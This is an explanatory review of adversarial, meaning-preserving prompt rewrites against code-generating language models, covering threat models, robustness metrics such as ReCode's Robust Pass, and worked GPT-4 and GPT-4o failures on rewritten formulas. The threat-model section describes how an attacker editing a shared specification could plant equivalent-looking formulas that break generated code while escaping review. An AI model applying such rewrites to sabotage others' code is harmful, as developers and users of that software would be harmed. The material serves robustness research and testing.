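# Meaning-preserving prompt rewrites as attacks on code-generating language models

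## Code generators, prompts and what counts as an attack

A code generator is a language model that takes a description of a programming task, called the prompt, and returns a program. A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the form of the prompt without changing which programs are correct. For example, it might reword a sentence or add the same term to both sides of an equation. Code generators sometimes solve a task in one form and fail it in another, so an attacker can search for the form that does the most harm.

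These attacks draw on both software testing and machine-learning security. Software testers have long changed a program's input in ways that should not matter and checked whether the output changed. Researchers in machine-learning security have for years made small changes to images and sentences that cause models to make mistakes. Applying either method to code generators requires care about what the model does with a prompt and how to tell whether the resulting program is correct.

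### From prompt to program

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code generator, and a prompt format that many later experiments kept. The prompt gives a function's name and inputs (the signature), then a description in English (the docstring), often with an example or two, and the model has to write the body. One task has the function name `incr_list`, a description of the output as a list "with elements incremented by 1", and an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4].

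Many prompts also contain a formula. In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) write such a prompt as P(T, F), where T is the English text and F is the formula. An experimenter can then change F without changing T.

The model writes the program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

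In real systems, output at temperature 0 can vary between runs, although *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows the textbook account and describes it as deterministic. Computers round when they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, after which the texts diverge. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together). On the easy part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy across those combinations ranged from 0.79 to 2.31 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and was at most 0.37 in a 32-bit format.

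The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0, for reasons the user can't control. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers traced the variation to server load. Other people's requests change the batch size, which changes the order of additions in the model's computation.

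Programs with different text can behave the same way. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked a range of models, at temperature 0, to implement a priority queue, a standard data structure. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python files in 50 runs, and all 50 were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six versions in ten runs in Rust, and every version passed all the tests. But when Mistral Medium wrote Rust, only 31 of its 50 files compiled. A researcher who ran the original prompt once and a rewritten prompt once could easily have seen a success followed by a failure, and blamed the rewrite for a difference that was due to chance.

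With the newest models, experimenters can't set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says the service rejects any non-default temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page about a model launched in June 2026, says users must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has no temperature control. The remedy is to run every original and rewritten prompt several times. Sarker and colleagues chose the most deterministic settings they could find and ran each prompt five times.

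### How to tell whether the program is right

Comparing a generated program's text with that of a known correct program is a poor way to judge whether it works, because a task can have many correct programs. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of textual similarity. They instead used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

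The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes. To estimate it, an experimenter generates n programs for a task, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of programs that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. This is pass@1, and it is the figure that matters most for rewrites, since most users ask once and take what they get.

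The n programs have to be separate attempts at the task. Jiang and colleagues describe coding-agent evaluations that instead set n to the number of unit tests. In their examples, a program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, although both programs are wrong.

A pass@1 averaged over a benchmark also doesn't show how much the chance of passing varies between tasks. Chen and colleagues print three problems for which a single Codex program had a 0.9, a 0.17 and a 0.005 chance of passing. If the chance is 0.17 on every run, two runs of the *same* prompt will disagree about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). Disagreement between the original prompt and a rewrite has to exceed that background rate before it can be attributed to the rewrite.

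The tests can also be too weak to catch incorrect programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, which lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% because programs that had passed a handful of hand-written tests failed on inputs those tests didn't cover. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still uses the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, and reports that it has roughly 764 extra tests per problem.

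Differential testing replaces the fixed list of expected outputs with a reference solution, a program known to be correct. The experimenter runs the reference solution and the generated program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Sarker and colleagues did this with 100 random inputs per program, allowing a small tolerance for rounding and counting code that failed to compile as wrong.

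A single input that produces different outputs proves that two programs differ, but programs can agree on 100 inputs and still differ on the next, so differential testing can overstate a code generator's accuracy. Sarker and colleagues checked 100 generated programs by hand and found no wrong program that had passed, so the overstatement here is probably small. The test can also understate a model's ability, because a program that gets the mathematics right but never reads its input fails the comparison. The older open model CodeLlama wrote about 600 programs that ignored user input, so low scores for such a model partly measure how well it follows instructions about format.

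### Rewrites, misleading text and changed tasks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. The idea comes from classifiers, where it is easy to define. A slightly altered picture of a cat, for example, should still be labelled "cat". For a code generator, the program's behaviour has to stay the same, but the code itself can be quite different after the prompt is reworded and still be right.

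Here is a pair of formulas from Sarker and colleagues. The task is to find every b-digit number that is also the b-th power of a natural number a, and the prompt defines the number x by one of these:

- x = a^b
- x + b = a^b + b

Subtracting b from both sides of the second formula gives the first. For b = 2, the correct output for both prompts is 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81, so one reference solution works for both. GPT-4o nevertheless wrote programs that were not equivalent. Deleting only the b on the left of the second formula gives x = a^b + b, which looks just as similar to the original but produces different numbers. A correct program must now return those numbers instead of the old list. Because this edit changes the task, it can't count as an attack on the model's robustness, however far the score falls.

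Adding misleading text is a different kind of change. Suppose the prompt keeps x = a^b but adds a remark that some earlier program used x = b^a. The task is the same, and a careful reader would ignore the remark, but it adds information that suggests a wrong answer. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) traces this approach to Jia and Liang, who used distractor sentences to test models on reading comprehension. A model that fails on such a prompt is influenced by bad advice, but failing on x + b = a^b + b is stranger because that prompt contains no bad advice.

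Studies often group edits that preserve a prompt's meaning with edits that change it. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, include typos, misleading comments, renamed functions and "logic distortions" in the same set of attacks. A typo normally leaves the task unchanged, but distorted logic may well turn it into a different task. If an experiment pools the two, the drop in pass rate includes both real failures and programs that correctly implement the altered request.

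It is hard to tell whether a rewrite in ordinary English preserves a prompt's meaning. Liu and colleagues present "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" as requests with the same intent, but the second doesn't mention SQL, so a query in another database language would satisfy it. Sarker and colleagues say they rewrite formulas and leave the English unchanged to avoid such shifts in meaning, since algebra can settle whether two formulas are equivalent, while a person has to judge whether two sentences are. Their method doesn't apply to most programming requests, which contain no formula.

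### Who the attacker is supposed to be

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. Most papers on prompt rewrites assume a black-box attacker, who can send prompts and read the resulting programs but cannot see the model's parameters or training data. Sarker and colleagues add the restriction that the attacker may change the form of the formula but not its meaning. The attacker aims to get code that gives wrong results or does not compile.

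Other papers also assume the attacker has only black-box access, but they consider different goals. Liu and colleagues extend the goal to security holes, biased output and programs that never finish. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants to get insecure code from a service that promises secure code. It describes the harm as falling on the provider's reputation and on anyone who later builds on the software.

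The attack makes sense only if the attacker controls text that ends up in someone else's prompt. People normally write their own prompts, and someone who rewrites an equation in their own prompt to get a broken program mainly wastes their own time.

An attacker could change a prompt in several ways. Sarker and colleagues point to automated pipelines that feed specifications straight to a code generator with little human oversight. Anyone who can edit a shared specification could then change the prompt without access to the model. Liu and colleagues suggest an insider who alters prompts before submission, or an intruder who has broken into the server that handles them. Coding agents probably give attackers more opportunities. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent as a loop in which the model reads files, searches the web, runs commands and tests, and tries again, so much of what the model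 reads comes from people other than the user.

An attacker who controls the prompt could simply ask for malicious code, so the best reason to rewrite a formula instead is concealment. A reviewer who checks x + b = a^b + b against the intended formula will find it correct, and if the program later fails, people will blame the model. However, the attacker has little control over how the program fails, and an agent that compiles and tests its own work should catch the cruder failures before they cause harm. Rewrites seem least useful to an insider or someone who has broken into a server, since both have much more direct methods available. A contributor to a shared specification has a better reason to preserve the meaning, because other people will read the edits.

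The tests are worth running even if there is no attacker. Formulas copied into a prompt keep the form they had in a textbook or another program, and two colleagues will describe the same function in different words. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) explicitly includes unintentional variation by users in its threat model, as well as deliberate attacks. Performance on the worst rewrite matters against an attacker, who will choose that rewrite, but performance on typical wordings is more useful to an ordinary user.

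Accidental differences of this kind may matter for recent models too, although the evidence is thin. In an experiment that did not involve an attack, Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two sets of standing instructions that differed only in the name they gave the agent. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. The experiment had only ten tasks, so poor results on two of them would be enough to produce that gap.

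## How robustness to rewording is measured

Testing a code generator on several wordings of each task produces a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each task and a column for each wording. Several metrics reduce this grid to a single number, but they can rank the same models differently, and some give a poor score to a model that wording doesn't affect.

### The robustness degree

Sarker and colleagues build their measure from two kinds of equivalence. Two formulas, such as x = a^b and x + b = a^b + b, are equivalent if they have the same value whenever their variables do. Two programs are equivalent if they accept the same inputs and return the same output for each. The program definition treats a program as a mathematical function, so it leaves out programs that run forever or can return different outputs for the same input.

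Sarker and colleagues first define a code generator G as *syntactically robust* if, for any text T and any two equivalent formulas F₁ and F₂, the programs G(P(T, F₁)) and G(P(T, F₂)) are equivalent. They point out two problems with this definition. It doesn't require any program to be correct, so a generator that answers every prompt with a program that prints 0 would count as robust. It also fails a model for a single deviant program among thousands.

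Comparing each program with a reference solution solves the first problem, and counting the matches solves the second:

robustness degree = (rewritten formulas whose program matches the reference solution) / (all rewritten formulas tried)

If a prompt has 20 rewritten formulas and 15 of the resulting programs match, the degree is 75%. Sarker and colleagues tried up to 20 rewritten formulas at each syntactic distance from one to five, where the distance is the number of formula rewrites applied in sequence. This produced about 4,000 rewritten prompts from 52 originals. The degree depends on which rewrites the experimenter includes, so degrees from different sets aren't directly comparable.

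### Worst-case measures

The robustness degree is an average, but an attacker needs only one wording that makes the model fail. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of small edits to programming prompts, therefore counts a task as solved only if the model solves every rewritten version of it. For each task and type of edit, it generates s versions at random (s = 5 in the main experiments). It then computes three scores.

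**Robust Pass** is the worst-case pass rate. If the model writes one program per prompt, it is simply the share of tasks solved under all s rewrites. If the model writes n programs per prompt, the experimenter groups them into n rounds, each with one program for every rewrite, and counts the rounds rc in which all s programs pass. The formula for pass@k then carries over, with rc in place of the number of passing programs:

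Robust Pass = 1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

**Robust Drop** compares this with the ordinary pass rate on the original prompts:

Robust Drop = (pass@k − Robust Pass) / pass@k

Robustness can be measured as a relative drop, which is the fall in pass rate divided by the original pass rate. Some studies compute the drop from the average pass rate on rewritten prompts, which gives a smaller number than the worst-case pass rate would. Either way, a relative drop doesn't show how many tasks the model stops solving. A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 90% to 45% are both relative drops of 50%, but the second involves nine times as many tasks.

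**Robust Relative** is the share of tasks whose result changes under at least one rewrite, whether from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Wang and colleagues say that changes from fail to pass are "(arguably)" a sign of poor robustness too. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) treats this sensitivity as an opportunity, since rewording may turn a failing prompt into a passing one. Rewording can also improve recent models' average scores. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three versions of the requirements for 38 tasks, three times each. The mean score for working functions was 0.418 for the original version and 0.492 for the paraphrased one.

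The three scores can each favour a different model. These are ReCode's results for edits to the English descriptions in HumanEval, on three models from 2022 or earlier:

| Model | Original pass rate | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B (Python version) | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen 2B (Python version) | 23.2% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

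The largest model has the best Robust Pass, the smallest has the best Robust Drop, and GPT-J has the best Robust Relative, probably because it solves so few tasks in any wording that few results can change. In the first row, CodeGen 16B solved 50 of the 164 tasks in their original form and 21 under every edit, while the result changed for 58. If the 21 were all among the original 50, 29 tasks went from right to wrong and another 29 from wrong to right under at least one edit. Robust Drop counts only the tasks that went from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores.

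The number of rewrites matters too, because a worst-case rate can only fall as more are added. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the model succeeds on five versions (s = 5) of each of ten types of edit, or up to 50 prompts. Wang and colleagues tried values of s up to 10 and saw the drops begin to level off. They chose five because the computation grows in proportion to s. Researchers still use these scores. Liu and colleagues applied all three to Llama 3 and CodeLlama, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses Robust Pass to study translation from C to Rust.

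### Why a worst-case rate needs a repeated-run control

Suppose a model solves every task with probability 0.9, whatever the wording, and all runs are independent. With five rewrites of each task, the average pass rate will be 90%. The worst-case rate will be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, because all five runs have to succeed. Robust Drop will be (0.90 − 0.59) / 0.90, or 34%. Robust Relative will be about 47%, because 37% of tasks will seem to break and 10% will seem to recover. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that rewording breaks a third of the model's correct programs, when it has no effect.

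Five runs of the *unchanged* prompt would also give 59%, so a worst-case rate needs a repeated-run control. An experimenter who runs five rewrites once each should also run the original prompt five times with the same settings and count the tasks on which all five runs succeed. Rewording can explain only the difference between the two rates.

Research on AI agents calls the control figure pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents for tasks such as customer service, defines it as the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. For example, if 9 of 10 runs succeed, the estimate for k = 5 is 126/252, or 0.5. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, and this shortcut tends to overestimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework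 for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the shortcut can count the same run more than once, as if each were a new run.

The benchmark's average pass rate isn't enough to calculate the control either. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has an average of 90%, but five reruns will all succeed on 90% of tasks, not the 59% expected if every run had an independent 90% chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a related inequality: when runs share some hidden condition that affects their success, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as independence would predict. Differences in difficulty between tasks also raise the benchmark figure. With an average of 90%, 59% is therefore about the lowest figure that reruns alone should produce. But if five rewrites each break a different tenth of the tasks, the average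 is still 90% and the worst-case rate is 50%.

How much the control matters depends on the settings. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) reran agent tasks at temperature 0 in three set-ups, and only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of outcomes ever changed. Prompt changes that preserved the meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times as large as the reruns did. ReCode also used greedy decoding, so chance variation between runs probably explains little of the performance drops it reported.

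Newer models that don't allow temperature 0 may vary more between runs, and an average can hide this variation. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 requirements. A worst-case score would reflect those changes.

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) includes a thorough control, although it concerns product recommendations instead of code. The study ran 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at two levels of reasoning effort per model, for a total of 6,000 runs. It completed these within one day and interleaved the models, so that a temporary problem at one provider would be less likely to distort the comparison. By contrast,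 *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for often reporting pass@1 from a single run and rarely stating how many runs they used.

### Weak models and fragile models

The robustness degree has a different weakness. It scores correctness, so it also counts failures that rewording did not cause. A model that solves four of ten tasks in every wording and fails the other six in every wording has a degree of 40%, although rewording never changes which tasks it solves. A second model that solves all ten original prompts but only 80% of the rewritten ones has a degree of 80%. It looks twice as robust, even though rewording caused all its failures.

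Sarker and colleagues say that Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama often wrote C++ or Python when the prompt asked for C, which lowered their robustness degree. A model that uses the wrong language will probably do so whether it gets the original formula, x = a^b, or the rewritten one, x + b = a^b + b. The simplest way to separate such failures from the effects of rewording is to compare the degree with the pass rate on the original formulas, which they also report.

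Another remedy is to count only the tasks that the model solved before they were reworded. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) describes one such measure, robust accuracy, which Zhuo and colleagues used on Codex. If the model solved r of the tasks before rewording and still solves n of those r afterwards, its robust accuracy is n/r. The attack success rate is one minus this figure. The first imaginary model now scores 100% and the second 80%, which is the right order.

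Testing rewrites only on tasks the model solved on its first run lets in some tasks that it solved by luck. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 0.3 chance in the other half. Three quarters of the tasks it solves on the first run will come from the easier half. If the experimenter runs the same prompts again, the model will solve only 75% of the tasks that qualified (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3). That looks like an attack success rate of 25%, even though the prompts have not changed. To control for this, the experimenter can choose the tasks using one set of runs and then compare the rewrites with a fresh set of runs on the original prompts.

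*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure of stability separate from the usual correctness scores. It tests 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 14,760 variants of HumanEval tasks, about 90 per task, written to convey different emotions and personalities. A generator that always prints 0 would score well on stability alone, so the measure is useful only alongside a pass rate.

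### Distance to failure

All the measures so far count failures, whereas Paul and colleagues measure how much the wording must change before the generated program breaks. They focus more on ordinary users who choose different words than on attackers, but the idea comes from research on adversarial images, which commonly tests how small a change can fool a classifier.

They define two distances for a task description t. Here d(t, x) is the distance between t and a reworded description x:

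- minimal distance to failure = the smallest d(t, x) for which the model fails on x
- maximal safe distance = the largest d(t, x) for which the model succeeds on x and on every description closer to t

For images, the maximal safe distance and the minimal distance to failure are equal, because a change can always be slightly larger or smaller. For text they can differ, because only a limited number of descriptions lie within any given distance of the original. Suppose the nearest paraphrases are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the model succeeds on the first two and fails on the third. The maximal safe distance is then 0.2 and the minimal distance to failure is 0.5. Paul and colleagues prove that the safe distance never exceeds the failure distance and that no description lies strictly between them. They report the average of each distance over all tasks.

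Their search works as follows:

1. For each word in the description, find the five nearest words in GloVe, a system that represents words as lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur together.
2. Make paraphrases by replacing between one and five words. This produced an average of 236 paraphrases per task.
3. Measure the distance from each paraphrase to the original and sort the list, nearest first.
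4. Ask the model for a program from the original description, then from each paraphrase in order, and stop at the first failure.
5. If there is no failure, make more paraphrases and repeat.

The last success and the first failure give the two distances. Because the search stops early, it needed about 13 to 17 requests to the model per task on average. The result is exact only if the list contains every allowed wording up to the first failure. Paul and colleagues accept that this is hard or impossible to verify. If the list misses a closer wording that fails, the model looks more robust than it is.

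The result also depends on how distance is measured. Paul and colleagues tried ten metrics, based on shared words, the number of edits or numerical representations of the sentences. The metric that separated the models best uses RoBERTa, a neural network, to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. A high score at the first failure is bad because it means the model failed on a description very close to the original.

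The experiment covered 900 Java tasks and four old models: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B. The average RoBERTa scores at the first failure were 1.04 for Gemini Pro, 1.09 for Codex, 1.19 for Llama 2 and 1.20 for Falcon. On this metric, Gemini Pro was significantly more robust than the other three, and Codex was significantly more robust than Falcon. The ranking is less certain than those averages suggest, because only 12 of the 60 comparisons across all ten metrics were significant, and four of those 12 came from RoBERTa. The size of the differences is also unclear. The averages for Codex and Falcon differ by about 0.117, but the significance test for the same pair gives a mean difference of 0.007.

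Models failed on closer paraphrases when the task was more complex. Paul and colleagues measured complexity by the number of independent paths through the reference solution, from one to six. The correlation between complexity and the RoBERTa score at failure was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the four models. These correlations use the average score at each complexity level, so they show a steady trend but not how well complexity predicts the result for a single task. Models were also less robust on multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures than on arrays and strings.

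Across tasks, the first failure typically came after replacing two or three words, each with roughly its second or third nearest neighbour. This is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because a near neighbour in GloVe is often a poor synonym. One task asks for a program "to replace a specified character with another character", and its paraphrases include "replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues allow such errors on purpose, because real users choose wrong words too. Their distances therefore measure tolerance of garbled instructions as well as sensitivity to rewrites that preserve the meaning.

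It is also unclear what Paul and colleagues counted as a failure. When describing their method, they say they compared the program from each paraphrase with the model's own program from the original description, but when discussing the study's validity, they say they compared programs with a reference program. Under the first rule, a model would fail if it wrote a wrong program from the original description and a correct one from a paraphrase.

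A single chance mismatch ends the search, so it needs a control that repeats the same prompt, but it has none. If a model's programs differed by chance on 7% of requests, the search would stop after about 14 requests on average even if paraphrasing had no effect, and the observed averages were mostly 14 or 15. Chance might also explain part of the trend with complexity, since a model's answers are likely to vary more on harder tasks. Running the same search on identical copies of the original description would show how much of the measured distance is due to wording.

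## Rewriting the formula in a prompt

Sarker and colleagues rewrite only the formula in a prompt, following fixed rules that a computer can apply.

### The grammar and the rules

A grammar is a set of rules for building complicated expressions out of simple ones. The grammar that Sarker and colleagues use defines which formulas their method covers. An arrow means "can be" and a bar means "or":

- F → E = E | E (a formula is an equation or a single expression)
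- E → N | S | V | U | E + E | E − E | E × E | E / E | E ^ E | (E)
- U → sin(E) | cos(E) | tan(E) | log(E) | ln(E) | V(E) | V′(V), where V′(V) is a derivative
- N → any whole or decimal number, positive or negative
- S → a | b | c | d | e (coefficients)
- V → x | y | z (variables or functions)

For example, we can build a × x + b = 0 by starting with E = E, expanding the left side to E + E, expanding the first E of that sum to E × E, and filling in a, x, b and 0. The printed grammar has no inequalities or array positions, but one of the published examples compares array elements, so the software must accept slightly more than the printed grammar does.

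There are 18 rewrite rules for equations and 12 for expressions. An equation rule does the same thing to both sides. An expression has only one side, so a rule that adds something to it must also take it away again. In these examples, I stands for a coefficient or any number except zero:

| Operation | Equation E₁ = E₂ becomes | Expression E becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Division | E₁ / I = E₂ / I | E × I / I |
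| Multiplication | E₁ × I = E₂ × I | E × I / I |
| Addition | E₁ + I = E₂ + I | E + I − I |
| Subtraction | E₁ − I = E₂ − I | E + I − I |

Other rules change the order of a sum or product, add zero, multiply by one or rename a variable.

*Syntactic Robustness for LLM-based Code Generation* (Sarker, Downing and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a smaller set of rules, made up of the four equation rules in the table plus one that swaps the two sides. Those rules allowed only coefficients already in the equation, whereas the 2026 rules can also bring in new numbers.

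### Syntactic distance

A program can apply the rules repeatedly, feeding each result back in, and each rewrite adds one to the syntactic distance. Here is a linear equation taken from distance 0 to distance 3:

| Distance | Rewrite | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | a × x + b = 0 |
| 1 | add a to both sides | a × x + a + b = a |
| 2 | multiply both sides by b | (a × x + a + b) × b = a × b |
| 3 | subtract 5 from both sides | (a × x + a + b) × b − 5 = a × b − 5 |

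The solution is x = −b/a in every row. For example, with a = 2 and b = 6, x is −3, and both sides of the last equation equal 7.

The order of the rewrites matters, so the number of possible formulas grows quickly. For example, multiplying by b before adding a gives a different formula, (a × x + b) × b + a = a. With the five rules used in 2024, an equation with two coefficients has nine versions at distance 1, two for each of the four arithmetic rules and one for swapping the sides. At distance 5 there are up to 9⁵, or 59,049, sequences of rewrites, though some lead to the same formula. Sarker and colleagues tried 20 formulas per equation at each distance above 1, so their results for long sequences come from a small sample.

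The number of rewrites can overstate how much a formula has changed. For example, adding b and then subtracting it takes two steps but returns the original formula. The 2024 experiment excluded sequences that cancel in this way. For most of the attacks in the 2026 paper, Sarker and colleagues went further by generating every formula one rewrite away, then every new formula two rewrites away, and so on, so a formula's distance is always the fewest rewrites needed to reach it. This distance still doesn't measure difficulty, because swapping the two sides of an equation counts as much as dividing both by a coefficient.

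### How GPT models got rewritten formulas wrong

One prompt asks for a C program that takes two arrays and returns true if they have an element in common. It gives the task as a formal specification with two conditions. If the program returns true, some pair of elements must satisfy a formula, and if it returns false, every pair must differ. Sarker and colleagues wrote the formula in two ways:

- `a[i] == b[j]`
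- `(a[i]) * 7 - (b[j]) * 7 == (b[j]) * 7 - (b[j]) * 7`

The right side of the longer version is always zero, so the formula holds exactly when 7 × (a[i] − b[j]) is zero, that is, when the two elements are equal. GPT-4o handled the short version with a loop that compares elements and returns true at the first match. Given the longer version, it wrote a program that was not equivalent.

This failure is surprising because the rewrite changed only one of the two conditions. The other, still in its plain form, required a[i] and b[j] to differ for every pair when the answer is false, so it was still fairly obvious from the prompt what the program should compare.

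The other published GPT-4o failure involves the b-digit numbers that are also b-th powers. When the prompt defined x by x = a^b, GPT-4o's program contained this line:

`long long x = pow(a, b);`

When the prompt used x + b = a^b + b, the program contained these two instead:

`long long aPowerB = pow(a, b);`
`long long x = aPowerB + b;`

GPT-4o set x equal to the whole right side without subtracting the b added on the left, so every value of x is too large by b. For b = 2 and a = 4, the program gives x = 18 instead of 16.

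GPT-4 had made a similar mistake in the 2024 experiment. Given a × x + a + b = a, it wrote a program that computes x = (a − b)/a, although the answer is −b/a. With a = 2 and b = 6, the program gives −2 instead of −3. Its answer would be right for a × x + b = a, so this program also solves the equation without the term added on the left.

Some of the formulas that cause errors look natural enough to appear in a textbook. A single rewrite turned the quadratic equation a × x² + b × x + c = 0 into a × x² + b × x = −c. To solve it, a program needs the discriminant, b² − 4ac. GPT-4 computed b² − 4a(−c) instead, as if −c were the constant on the left side. For a = 1, b = 5 and c = 6, the correct roots are −2 and −3, but the wrong discriminant gives 1 and −6. Sarker and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4 could avoid this error on quadratics that were further from the original.

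### Translation prompts and reasoning prompts

The damage depends on what the program has to do with the formula. Sarker and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts about gravity. Both give the force between two bodies of masses a and b at distance d as

F = 9.8 × a × b / d²

(The prompts call 9.8 the gravitational constant. That is bad physics, but the expected answers use the same number.)

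One prompt asks for a program that computes the force. This is a translation prompt, since the model can copy the right side almost directly into C. The other asks for the work needed to move one body from distance c to distance e while the other stays fixed. This is a reasoning prompt. The force changes along the way, so the model has to integrate it from c to e, which gives

work = 9.8 × a × b × (1/c − 1/e)

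For a = 2, b = 3, c = 1 and e = 2, the work is 29.4.

Suppose an attacker changes the right side of the force formula to 9.8 × a × b / d² + 7 − 7. A model that copies this into a program without understanding it will still compute the right force. To compute the work, however, it has to notice that the sevens cancel or carry them correctly through the integration.

A model can safely copy the formula from the prompt into its code only if the rewrite keeps the wanted quantity by itself on one side. If the attacker multiplies both sides by a, the prompt gives a formula for F × a, and a program that copies the right side will return a force that is too large by a factor of a. Even for a simple evaluation, the model then has to solve for F first.

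### Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

Sarker and colleagues describe their rewrites as unambiguously meaning-preserving, which is correct for ordinary algebra with non-zero coefficients. The claim is less certain when a coefficient can be zero or when someone copies the formula into C, where arithmetic doesn't exactly follow the rules of algebra.

The rules forbid dividing by the number 0, but they allow dividing by a coefficient such as a, whose value is unknown until the program runs. If a turns out to be 0, the divided equation has no meaning. Multiplying both sides by a coefficient that turns out to be 0 gives 0 = 0, which is true for every x. To avoid both problems, the 2024 prompts include an instruction to assume that no coefficient is 0. The prompt about work against gravity includes the same assumption, and the one about powers restricts b to values from 1 to 19. An attacker who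 applied these rules to a real specification with no such guarantee could change the task.

If a rewrite renames x to y in the formula but the English text still says "all possible x", the prompt no longer makes clear what the program should return. Renaming a variable preserves the prompt's meaning only if the English text uses the new name too or never mentions the variable.

Division is also risky when the values are integers. In algebra, a[i]/7 = b[j]/7 is equivalent to a[i] = b[j]. But C discards the remainder when it divides integers, so 14/7 and 20/7 both equal 2. A program that copied the rewritten comparison would treat 14 and 20 as equal. Anyone who checked the program against the reference solution would then blame the model for a difference that the rewrite introduced, although a careful programmer should have seen the danger.

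Multiplication can overflow, meaning the result is too large for the space the computer gives it. A standard 32-bit integer overflows when multiplied by 7 if it is above 306,783,378, and the C language doesn't define what happens next. On most machines the number wraps around to the other end of the range. Multiplying by 7 would then be harmless, because two different integers multiplied by the same odd number stay different even after wrapping. Multiplying by 2, however, would turn both 0 and −2,147,483,648 into 0, and the program would wrongly report a match.

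Rounding caused a mismatch in an experiment by Sarker and colleagues. They rewrote a × log(x) = b, whose solution is x = 10^(b/a), as b/a² = log(x)/a. One generated program computed 10^(b/(a × a) × a), which is algebraically equivalent, but its output for a = 27 and b = 427 did not match the reference solution. The answer is about 6.5 × 10¹⁵, and at that size the computer's standard format for decimal numbers can store only whole numbers. The test allowed an error of 0.02, so even the smallest rounding difference made the program fail.

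The same problem can occur even when the formula is unaltered. GPT-4o's program for x = a^b uses `pow`, which works in the same decimal format. For a = 9 and b = 17, the answer is 16,677,181,699,666,569, which the format can't store exactly, so the program's result will be off by one.

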